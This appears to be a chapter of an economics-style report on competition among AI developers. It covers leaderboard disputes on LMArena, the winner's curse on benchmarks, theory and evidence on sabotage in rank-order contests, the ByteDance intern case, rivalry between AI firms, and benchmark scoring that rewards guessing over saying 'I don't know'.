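Another dispute was partly about what counts as an open model. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only models whose developers release everything needed to rebuild them. The current version of the paper puts it at 8.9%, and adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena also said it deliberately shows the best models more often because users prefer them. This is a reasonable way to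 run a free chat service, but it gives the leading developers more data.

LMArena was right that the training experiment did not measure performance on Arena itself, since a language model judged the replies instead of users voting on them. Singh and colleagues defend their use of ArenaHard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models, and it might not hold for a model trained to do well on this kind of question.

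### How much the best of several versions gains

The most important disagreement was about how many points a developer can gain by testing several versions and releasing the best. Arena estimates each rating from a limited number of votes, so every rating includes some luck. Suppose a developer tests several equally good versions, and each rating has a typical error of 10 points. The table shows how far the highest rating will be above the version's true rating, on average.

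| Versions tested | Average gain from luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. The gain is also proportional to the error, so four times as many votes per version would halve the gain.

On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its votes. In spring 2026, the first-placed model won 58% of its votes against the 20th, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or about three points per place. If the gaps are even, a model that gains 15 points by luck rises about five places.

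In practice, versions also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. If the true ratings of ten versions vary by 10 points, as much as the errors do, the highest-rated version will on average appear 22 points better than a typical one, with half of that lead due to quality and half to luck. LMArena defended private testing on these grounds, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

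Singh and colleagues tried to measure the effect of luck directly. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

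LMArena objected that the two copies' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, and by the usual statistical standard the ratings were therefore consistent with equal quality, as we would expect of identical models. If the margins are the usual 95% ranges, two copies will differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the leaderboard still ranked one copy several places above the other, and a developer with both results could have published the better one. A reader who looks only at the order does not see the margins. Hays and colleagues note that a year later Arena still did not give tied models the same rank.

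The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This matches the table if the typical error is 5 points instead of 10, so it is plausible for models with that many votes. A gain of 100 points would require a typical error of about 65 points, or versions that really differed a great deal.

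LMArena added that the advantage from luck soon disappears, because users keep voting after the release. How soon depends on whether the site keeps the votes from the private test. If a version had 2,000 votes in testing and gets 2,000 more afterwards, a 15-point advantage from luck falls to about 7.5 points. It takes 18,000 new votes to reduce it to 1.5. If the site discards the old votes, the advantage disappears at once. Hays and colleagues recommend this, since private testing then doesn't harm the ranking and still helps developers choose a version. But many people will read about a new model on the day of its launch, when it has few new votes.

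LMArena first responded that it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison complained that this missed the point, because developers could still pick the highest-scoring version and quietly withdraw the rest. LMArena then partly addressed his complaint by announcing that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. It also promised to mark retired models. Singh and colleagues had wanted more, including permanent publication of every result and a limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. Under LMArena's rule, a developer who tests exactly ten versions gets no label, although testing that many already adds 15 points through luck in the example above.

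Maverick fell from second place to 35th because the released model was different from the experimental one. Going by the table, the drop is far larger than luck would produce. A rule about fresh votes would not have helped, because users really did prefer the experimental version. Only a requirement to rank the model that people can use would have prevented the confusion.

### The winner's curse on other leaderboards

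A leaderboard tends to overrate its leader even if every developer submits only one model, because the highest score usually reflects good luck as well as quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the object is worth.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect on 14 benchmarks. Most were sets of tasks, and none were rankings by users' votes. For SWE-bench Verified, they took the results of 173 entries on its 500 tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the entries on that sample, and measured how much better the winner scored on it than on the full set. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the differences, and scaled the result down because a sample of 268 tasks is noisier than the full 500.

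Two entries shared the lead with 79.2%. The method estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high, which would make the true figure about 78.3%. Each leader came first in only about 30% of the repeated draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues could not reliably separate the top 13 entries.

The highest score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. This means that beating the record by half a point is weak evidence that the new model is better. The seven small increases were not necessarily due to luck, though, because each new leader overtook an old one whose score was probably too high as well, so part of the error cancels out.

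On the 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and on 12 of them several models shared the top group. To test their correction, the researchers ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem, because they are still a sample. Adding questions helps, but halving the overestimate takes four times as many.

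### Entering the same model twice

A developer can also enter copies of the same model publicly and let the best-placed one attract attention. Each copy collects its own votes, so each has its own chance of a lucky rating. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. They assume that developers care about their highest-ranked model, not the average of all their models.

Suppose ten developers each enter one model, and the models are all equally good. Each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model, there are 14 entries and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. With enough copies, the chance approaches 100%.

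Copies also change the competition, because every model is compared with them. Hays and colleagues call this the new-competitor effect, and it can help or hurt the developer. They prove that the effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes for each pair. Another copy then helps the developer whenever the model has a realistic but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard that matters to the developer. The proof assumes that all voters judge quality in the same way and that Arena's formula is correct, so better voters would not remove the incentive to submit copies.

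They simulated the effect with Arena's published ratings from 1 January 2026, which they treated as the models' true quality. On some leaderboards, one extra copy moved certain models up by about eight places on average. The biggest gains were on specialised leaderboards, such as the one for coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. Models in crowded parts of the ranking benefited most, because a few points gained by luck can move a model past many others. The very best and worst models gained almost nothing.

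A ban on copies would be hard to enforce. Arena can't inspect a commercial model, and a developer could change a copy slightly so that it no longer counted as identical. Hays and colleagues suggest a rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, that works without detecting copies. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. Arena then calculates the ratings as usual, but if a model is rated higher than one its developer ranked above it, Arena lowers the first model's rating to match.

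Suppose a developer enters two copies, A and B, and ranks A first. If the votes give A 1410 and B 1390, the developer's best rating is 1410. If they give A 1390 and B 1410, the rule lowers B to 1390, so the best rating is 1390. In both cases the best rating is A's, so entering the second copy no longer helps, because the developer had to rank the copies before knowing which would be lucky.

In the simulations, this removed nearly all the benefit of copying, although a few models still gained up to about two places. The ranking also became more accurate, because developers' knowledge of their own models corrected some of the noise in the votes. Accuracy still improved when the developers made some mistakes, but not when their rankings were very poor.

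Developers may have reasons to rank their models dishonestly. For example, a company might have a strong commercial model that can't win the main leaderboard and a slightly weaker downloadable one that might lead its own class. If the company ranks them honestly, an unluckily low rating for the commercial model could also lower the downloadable one's. Applying the rule separately within each class solves this, but the resulting rankings may contradict one another.

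Timing is a harder problem, because a developer could enter one copy, wait for its rating, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one got a high rating by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this to future work. Their rule also can't prevent a case like Llama 4, in which the highly ranked model was not the one Meta released.

### Whether votes can be manipulated

All these methods work even when voters are honest. Someone could also try to influence the votes directly, and experiments with old data suggest that this could change a ranking considerably.

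In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to simulate people who vote to help one model or ask questions that suit it, and developers who enter extra models to help it. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining methods could raise a model by as many as 45. Such large shifts were exceptional and could take thousands of votes, but a rise of two or three places took less than 2% of the total votes. Models already near the top were harder to move.

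This is partly because Arena calculates all the ratings together. A model's position depends on how its rivals do against everyone else, so votes between two other models can change it. Extra entries can also change it, just as weak models could reorder the multi-task leaderboards that Hardt studied.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest change in votes that would put a different model in first place. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three or removing five was enough if those votes were carefully chosen. Random changes barely affected the ranking, so careless voters are not a great danger.

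This is less alarming than it sounds, because a handful of votes will decide between two models that are almost tied for first place, as in a close election. The researchers found much the same in a ranking of basketball teams, where 15 of nearly 110,000 results decided first place. When they required the new order to be outside the margins of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. They also chose the votes using the full data, which an outsider does not have.

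Both studies used stored votes, so neither tested the live site's defences. Singh and colleagues mention that Arena checks for automated voters, limits the number of votes from one internet address and looks for malicious users. The site has also collected far more votes than either data set contains. In a ranking based on two million votes, 2% would be 40,000 votes.

None of these researchers documents a real campaign to manipulate Arena's votes, either to promote a model or to demote a rival. Singh and colleagues did not look for one, and it would have been hard to find because LMArena removes suspicious votes before it releases its data. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried. But developers may also have had little need to, since the site let them test dozens of versions in private and release the one that users liked best.

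## Does rivalry lead to sabotage?

A developer that enters ten versions of a model on Arena improves its own chances without interfering with its rivals' models. Where prizes depend on rank, a competitor can also gain by making its rivals do worse. Economists have studied such sabotage since the 1980s, mostly among employees competing for promotion. They have found a good deal of it in laboratory experiments and in sport, where referees record the fouls. There is much less evidence from inside companies. A widely reported case at an AI developer involved an intern and his own colleagues.

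### What a rival's failure is worth

Firms often promote whoever does best in a group, because a manager can usually see who did better without measuring each person's output exactly. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that paying workers by rank can be as efficient as paying them for their individual output, at least if workers don't mind risk. That result leaves out anything employees might do to each other, which Lazear (1989) added in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*.

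Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, survey the research that followed. They write a contestant's payoff as

w₂ + p(e, s) × Δw − c(e, s)

Here w₂ is the loser's prize, and Δw, the prize spread, is how much more the winner gets. The chance of winning, p, depends on everyone's effort, e, and sabotage, s. The last term, c, is the burden of the contestant's own effort and sabotage, including the trouble of hiding sabotage and the risk of punishment.

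Suppose two equally good employees compete for a promotion. The winner will earn $80,000 and the loser $60,000, so the spread is $20,000. Each puts in extra work that costs them the equivalent of $3,000 and has a 50% chance of winning, so each can expect

60,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 − 3,000 = $67,000

One of them could raise their chance to 60% by keeping useful information from the other, at a cost of $500, and their payoff would rise to $68,500. If the other employee did the same, the chances would return to 50% and both would end up with $66,500, less than if neither had hidden anything. With a spread of only $4,000, the extra ten percentage points would be worth $400, which is less than the $500 cost, so neither would hide information. They would also gain nothing by hiding it if the firm paid each of them for their own output.

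Personnel managers often defend fairly equal pay by saying that it prevents conflict. Lazear noted that it could just as easily annoy the best workers, but concluded that when pay depends on rank, narrowing pay gaps somewhat is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour. However, narrower gaps also reduce effort.

Narrowing the spread can increase output if the damage from sabotage grows fast enough. Suppose effort and sabotage both rise in proportion to the spread. With a spread of $10,000, each employee produces 10 units of output and commits two acts of sabotage. With $20,000, each produces 20 units and commits four acts. If every act destroys two units, output after sabotage doubles from 6 to 12 units. But the damage may grow faster than the number of acts, because someone can work around one missing memo more easily than four. If two acts destroy four units and four acts destroy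 16, output after sabotage falls from 6 to 4 units when the spread doubles. Even when the damage is only proportional, the firm may prefer a smaller spread, because it has to pay people for tiring work and sabotage reduces what it gets in return.

In *Sabotage in Contests*, another overview of this research, Amegashie (2013) describes his own model, in which contestants respond to a growing prize only by working harder until it reaches a certain value, after which further increases add only sabotage. In such a contest, the steep prizes that Qiu and colleagues recommend would backfire.

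### Which rivals, and how many

If only first place is rewarded, the natural target for sabotage is the strongest rival. Suppose a developer expects to score 80 on a benchmark and its two rivals expect 84 and 70. Lowering the first rival's score by five points would put the developer in first place, but lowering the second's would not change who wins. Similarly, in a gunfight among three people, the best shooter is not necessarily the most likely to survive, because the other two may both aim at them first.

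Sabotage can drive away the best contestants or teach them to hide how good they are. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe experiments in which three people competed over several rounds. Those who led before the final round suffered the most sabotage, and the prospect of it made people work less in the early rounds. When the experimenters kept the interim results secret, early effort recovered. A public leaderboard instead shows everyone which rival to worry about.

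Which rival contestants target for sabotage depends on how the prizes are awarded. If everyone except the last-placed contestant wins something, contestants do better by harming the weakest, to make sure somebody else comes last. In a contest between teams, a team can benefit from sabotaging the other side's weakest member if that side depends on everyone's contribution.

Sabotage should also be less attractive when there are many rivals, because harming one of them helps all the others too. Suppose several equally good contestants compete for $1 million, and one of them can eliminate one rival. With two contestants, the saboteur's chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, which is worth $500,000. With ten, it rises from 10% to 11.1%, which is worth about $11,000, and the eight remaining rivals each gain as much without taking any risk.

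There is little evidence on whether people behave this way. In one experiment the number of contestants made no difference, but each act of sabotage hurt all the opponents, so no other contestant benefited. Sabotage probably depends on the number of close rivals. Studies of football and horse racing found more sabotage between well-matched opponents. A leaderboard may list 200 models while only three or four have a chance of coming first.

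### Laboratories, workplaces and sport

Sabotage is usually secret, so researchers have mostly studied it in laboratories, where they can record every choice. The economists Harbring and Irlenbusch had participants compete in groups of four, choosing how hard to work and how much to sabotage the others. In one version the experimenters fixed the prizes, and in another an additional participant played the employer and set them. Amegashie reports that both effort and sabotage rose with the winner's prize. Sabotage was also higher when the employer set the prizes, perhaps because participants minded less about harming an employer they thought was stingy.

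In a later experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch let the employer and the contestants talk to each other. The two sides agreed on small prize spreads in return for high output, and sabotage fell. It also fell when the instructions described the task as a job and called the harmful option "sabotage". Since the amount of sabotage in a laboratory depends partly on the wording, we can't use it to estimate how common sabotage is in an office where people know they are committing it. The effect of the prize spread is more convincing, because several other experiments found it too.

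Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) made the setting more like an office. Participants did a clerical task, then privately judged the quantity and quality of each other's work. They could improve their own ranking by marking a competitor down, and many did. People who expected unfair marks put in less effort, which lowered output before any marking began. Participants faced no penalty for underreporting in this experiment, whereas a real colleague might find out and retaliate.

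People sometimes sabotage rivals even when a higher rank earns them no money. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid participants a fixed wage and found that they worked harder when they learned how they ranked. When participants could also pay to damage others' results, some did, and the group put in less effort than with rankings alone. This suggests that a leaderboard could provoke some sabotage even if a high place brought no customers.

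The evidence from real workplaces is weaker. Drago and Garvey (1998) surveyed employees in Australian manufacturing and found that they helped their colleagues less when promotion brought larger gains. Chowdhury and Gürtler take this as a sign that sabotage matters, because they see sabotage as the opposite of help. But an employee who works harder for a promotion has less time to help others, and may not want to harm anyone.

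Sport offers better field data because officials record the offences. In 2009 judo stopped penalising each fighter's first offence in a category that includes unfairly breaking up an opponent's attack. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) compared 1,422 fights from the world championships before and after the change. Such offences became considerably more common, with lower-ranked fighters committing more of them and higher-ranked fighters suffering more. Something else may also have changed between the two championships, but the theory does predict that higher-ranked fighters would be targeted more.

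Spanish football provides a test of the effect of a wider prize spread. From the 1995–96 season, a win earned three points instead of two while a draw still earned one, which doubled the gain from turning a draw into a win. Teams then fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. A foul can be an accidental result of trying harder, but teams that were already winning also became more likely to have a player sent off, which looks more like an effort to stop the other side from playing.

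In some British horse races, officials make better horses carry more weight to even out the field. Brown and Chowdhury studied 9,646 races from 2010 and found that jockeys were substantially more likely to interfere with other horses, for example by bumping into them, in races with these added weights. Of the 2,564 cases alleged that year, 847 led to a guilty verdict. But evenly matched horses run closer together, so some of the extra interference may have been accidental.

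### Staff ranking at Microsoft

Chowdhury and Gürtler's first example is Microsoft under Steve Ballmer, its chief executive from 2000. Managers judged employees relative to one another, giving bonuses and promotions to those at the top. Employees at the bottom often feared for their jobs. One engineer reported that "people responsible for features will openly sabotage other people's efforts", and employees withheld information from colleagues to keep them from getting ahead.

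The system had most of the features that should encourage sabotage. Employees depended on one another's work, knew roughly who their rivals were, and could lose a great deal by falling a few places. The threat to those ranked lowest gave employees a reason to harm weak colleagues as well as strong ones.

Still, this is an anecdote that the survey takes from a 2013 news article, quoting one engineer. The survey doesn't count incidents or compare the ranked teams with similar teams that Microsoft didn't rank. The company's decline, which some commentators partly blamed on the ranking system, could have had many other causes. Another story in this literature, about an employee who won promotion by reading colleagues' messages and tampering with their calendars, came from a magazine editor describing a friend. At least three sets of economists have since repeated it.

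### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, messages spread through Chinese chat groups alleging that malicious code from an intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had reached more than 8,000 training chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The company said that reports of the damage were exaggerated and that its commercial products, including its large language models, were unaffected.

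ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that he acted because he was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources. ByteDance also said he had repeatedly denied involvement. In an October 2026 podcast, Tian admitted stopping another intern's programs and insisted that he had never denied what he did. Some of his former colleagues replied with a much more serious account of his conduct.

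The table compares the three versions, using the details in two Chinese reports, 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in some ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Work affected | A research project in one team | One other intern's programs | Two research projects |
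| Motive | Unhappy with the allocation of resources | To stop an intern who was taking others' computing time | Short of computing power for his own project |

The former colleagues say that, at its worst, the interference kept a video-generation project from training steadily for more than two or three hours. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the machines around the clock. They also say Tian joined the meetings held to find the fault. By their account, his project and the video project had received similar computing resources in April, but ByteDance began to favour the video project in June. If that is right, he interfered most with the rival that was pulling ahead.

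No court has confirmed these details. Some of the people who signed the account are lead authors of the video project, so they know the work well but also have a grievance. The trial court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of what ByteDance had asked for. It rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. Some reports say he also lost all his wages, but Tian says the 500,000 yuan consists of his wages and part of ByteDance's legal costs. As of mid-October 2026, the judgment had not been published and ByteDance's appeal was still pending.

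Tian's admission shows that he deliberately lowered a colleague's performance and took a risk to do it. Whether this counts as sabotage in the economists' sense depends on what he stood to gain. According to ByteDance, the interns were competing for a limited supply of chips, and stopping one person's programs left more for others. Tian says he was punishing someone who had broken the team's norms. Chowdhury and Gürtler treat punishment separately from sabotage because punishers often expect no material benefit, but they concede that the two can be impossible to tell apart.

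Nobody has suggested that Tian wanted a better place on a benchmark, but the case shows that competition for computing power can turn colleagues into rivals, and that one person with ordinary access can disrupt other people's training. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance gets Suxtnet'd, Taiwan Healthcare and Internet Democracy* speculated at the time that a competitor might have paid him, but offered no evidence. In the reports from 2026, neither ByteDance nor the former colleagues blame another company.

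ChinaTalk also assumed that whoever did this would never get a job again. In December 2024 a paper with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Yicai's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*. By October 2026 investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*. They were funding his research, and he has said he would now handle the situation more wisely. But the damage to a saboteur's reputation may be smaller than people who count on it to prevent sabotage think.

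Insiders sometimes cause damage for reasons other than rivalry. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes what prosecutors called Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. In September 2024 an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of another department's data, which completely stopped its model training. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted storage space to run an acquaintance's model on his employer's machines. The department lost far more than he gained, but he wasn't competing with it.

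### Hostile acts between AI companies

An intern can reach his colleagues' programs, but competing companies usually keep their machines and staff apart, which makes sabotage harder. Lazear noted that the American telephone company AT&T used to choose its presidents from its subsidiaries instead of its head office, where rivals for the job seemed to undermine one another more. An AI company that wants to hurt a competitor would therefore probably find it easier to use contracts, lawyers and recruiters than to interfere with the training of the competitor's models.

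Chowdhury and Gürtler's definition covers both legal and illegal acts. One way to apply it is to ask whether an act would still be worth doing if it did not harm the rival. If so, the harm may be only a side effect of ordinary competition.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a rival's model, is clearly not sabotage by this test. It improves the distiller's own model and leaves the rival's as good as it was, though the rival may lose customers and feel robbed. Blocking suspicious accounts or hiding part of a model's output to prevent distillation is mainly a defence. It denies the competitor some help, much as the Australian employees did when they stopped assisting their colleagues. A developer would commit sabotage if it fed a competitor false answers to make the competitor's model worse.

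Cutting off a rival's access is harder to classify. Suppose a developer sells its coding model to a competitor for $1 million a year and then refuses to renew the contract. The competitor's engineers work more slowly, and the developer loses the income. The refusal fits the definition of sabotage if the developer gave up the money to slow the competitor down, but it was a defence if the developer wanted to stop the competitor from copying the model. Economists have long studied tactics of the first kind, which they call "raising rivals' costs". The developer could have both motives, and it would have good reason to mention only the defensive one.

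A lawsuit over trade secrets is legitimate if someone really took them. It is sabotage if a company sues with little hope of winning, to distract a competitor's engineers and frighten its investors. The court's decision shows whether the claim was sound, but a company can bring a sound claim for hostile reasons.

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, though not about trade secrets, raises the same difficulty because Musk also controls a competing AI developer. According to Fudan University, he sought $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, the removal of Sam Altman and other executives, and OpenAI's return to an open-source, non-profit model. Together, these measures would have badly weakened a competitor. But Musk based his case on the company's promises to early donors, and a donor who owned no rival company could have the same complaint. The claim that he sued to harm a competitor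 is an inference from his position.

When a developer hires a researcher away from a rival, it can be paying both for the researcher's work and for the harm to the rival. Suppose the researcher's work would be worth $5 million to the developer, but the researcher asks for $7 million. The developer would normally refuse. But suppose losing the researcher would also delay the rival enough to raise the developer's chance of coming first by ten percentage points. If first place is worth $30 million more than second, the delay is worth another $3 million, and the developer gains by paying. Outsiders would see only a very high salary, which they could just as easily attribute to a shortage of good researchers.

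Some acts that harm a rival are useful to everyone else, as when Motorola exposed Intel's inflated processor scores. Chowdhury and Gürtler make a similar point about politicians who expose an opponent's lies. Voters are better informed, and the next politician has less reason to lie. An AI developer that proves a competitor's score was contaminated lowers the competitor's rank on purpose and at some expense, but buyers get a more accurate ranking.

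### Why sabotage would be hard to see

Large training runs often fail without sabotage. When a few machines among many behave strangely, the cause may be the hardware, the data, the settings or the program, and the fault may not recur when engineers look for it. ByteDance's staff had full access to their own machines, yet the company says they took about two months to find the culprit. An outsider would know only that a model was late or worse than expected, which also happens for many innocent reasons.

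Companies also have reasons to keep sabotage quiet. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but made its public statement in October, after the rumours had spread. A developer that admits it was sabotaged also admits to customers and investors that its security was poor. These accounts include no proven case of sabotage between AI developers, but as with vote manipulation on Arena, that is only weak evidence that they leave each other's work alone. They do have some reason for restraint, because a company that secretly delayed the leading model would take all the risk but share the benefit with every other developer near the top.

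## What happens to qualities the score leaves out

Competition could do damage even if developers left their rivals alone and every score were accurate. If developers work only on what the tests measure, other qualities may get worse, as the multitask model predicts, and competing products may become more alike. The evidence on similarity is fairly reassuring. Neglected qualities are a greater concern, though much of the evidence about them is indirect.

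### Do competing models grow alike?

Raman and colleagues examined whether Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations grew more alike between March 2024 and September 2026. They focused on eight categories that Arena has rated since 2024, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

Under their theory, developers can either specialize or end up alike. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in one ability and invests only in that ability. In another, the developers work in quite different ways, but one ability counts for 65% of the score, so both concentrate on it and their models end up with almost identical strengths.

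To compare real developers, the researchers removed the effects of overall quality and of categories in which every model rates highly. Suppose a developer's best model usually rates 20 points above average, and coding ratings are usually 10 points higher than other ratings. We would expect the model to rate 30 points above average in coding, so if it rates 45 above, the developer has a particular strength of 15 points in coding.

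By this measure, the typical pair of developers was hardly more alike than if the researchers had shuffled the ratings at random. Some strengths and weaknesses also lasted, with 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category staying on the same side of zero in every quarter. Cohere was consistently better at creative writing than its overall rating would suggest, and Anthropic was consistently worse in the English category. But these differences grew at first and have recently shrunk somewhat.

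Developers improved most where they were behind. Each time a developer replaced its best model, the researchers compared the improvement in each category with how far the old model had trailed the best rival. Across 106 replacements by 12 developers, each additional 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Other things being equal, a developer 40 points behind in mathematics and 10 behind in writing would gain about 14 points more in mathematics than in writing.

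Luck can produce the same pattern. If the old model's mathematics rating is too low by chance, the model looks further behind than it is, and its successor seems to have improved more than it did. Correcting for this barely changed the estimate. The researchers also split about 116,000 Arena contests at random and rated the same models on each half. Because the models were identical in both halves, any apparent catching up was due to luck. It came to about one point for every 10 points of gap, well short of 4.8.

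The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026 the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled.

Usage spread out too. The researchers measured this on OpenRouter with the effective number of developers,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is one developer's share of the text that models processed. Three developers with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% count as 1.9, and three with 40%, 30% and 30% count as 2.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026 this number became 2.7 times as large. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader still handled 70% of the text. OpenRouter's customers therefore seem to choose among several good models instead of all taking the top one, which gives the optimists' argument about buyers some support. But OpenRouter covers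 only part of the market, and it chooses the model automatically for some requests.

None of this shows that leaderboards caused the changes, because there is no comparable group of developers who competed without one. A developer that is behind in mathematics may improve quickly because easy gains remain or because it can copy others' published methods. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that competition and model development change together, which makes cause and effect very hard to separate. The study also covers only qualities that Arena's users judge.

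### Scores that reward guessing

Most benchmarks don't measure whether a model responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks reward models for inventing plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in partly blaming the tests, but their argument is easy to check.

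Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. On an ordinary benchmark, the second model scores higher, 64 to 60, although it gave 36 false answers and the first gave none.

A penalty for errors can reverse this. If a model has a probability p of being right and loses L points for a wrong answer, a guess is worth on average

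p − (1 − p) × L

while "I don't know" is worth nothing. To make guessing pay only when the model is more than t sure, the tester sets

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty L is 0.75/0.25, or 3. Guessing then loses 0.6 points on average at 60% confidence and gains 0.2 at 80%. With this penalty, the guesser in the example would score −44 and the honest model 60.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but perhaps less than it would give a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

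In a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues showed how this could lead a developer to reject a useful improvement. They had four models answer 4,326 factual questions, then added a simple check in which each model answered twice and said "I don't know" if its two answers disagreed. The table shows the share of correct answers on the ordinary test, then the average score when the question told the model how the tester would treat errors. That score is equivalent to losing one point for each wrong answer.

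| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalised score, no check | Penalised score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would keep the check if they watched the penalised score, but not if they watched only accuracy. Stating the penalty was not enough by itself. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The method is also somewhat artificial, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be.

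The problem starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text, rather than with leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers can reduce such errors with further training, but accuracy scores give them less reason to do so.

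Since November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis has published a score that penalises wrong answers. When announcing it, the firm argued that models should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as writing new code, an attempt can be useful even if it might fail (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and unanswered questions.

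These rates vary widely between developers. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and, in November, 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These companies face much the same leaderboards, so accuracy scoring doesn't force a developer to build a model that guesses.

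The scoring rule can decide which model comes first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, was 46, which means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% right and fewer than 5% wrong. Claude might still suit a student who can look up the answers afterwards, but a pharmacist who can't might prefer Gemini.

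Guessing has also fallen since Artificial Analysis began to measure it. The firm reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which led on accuracy at the time (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The rate for the next version was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The new score may have encouraged the decline, but so may customer complaints or OpenAI's own research. The firm replaced some of its questions in October, so the latest figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

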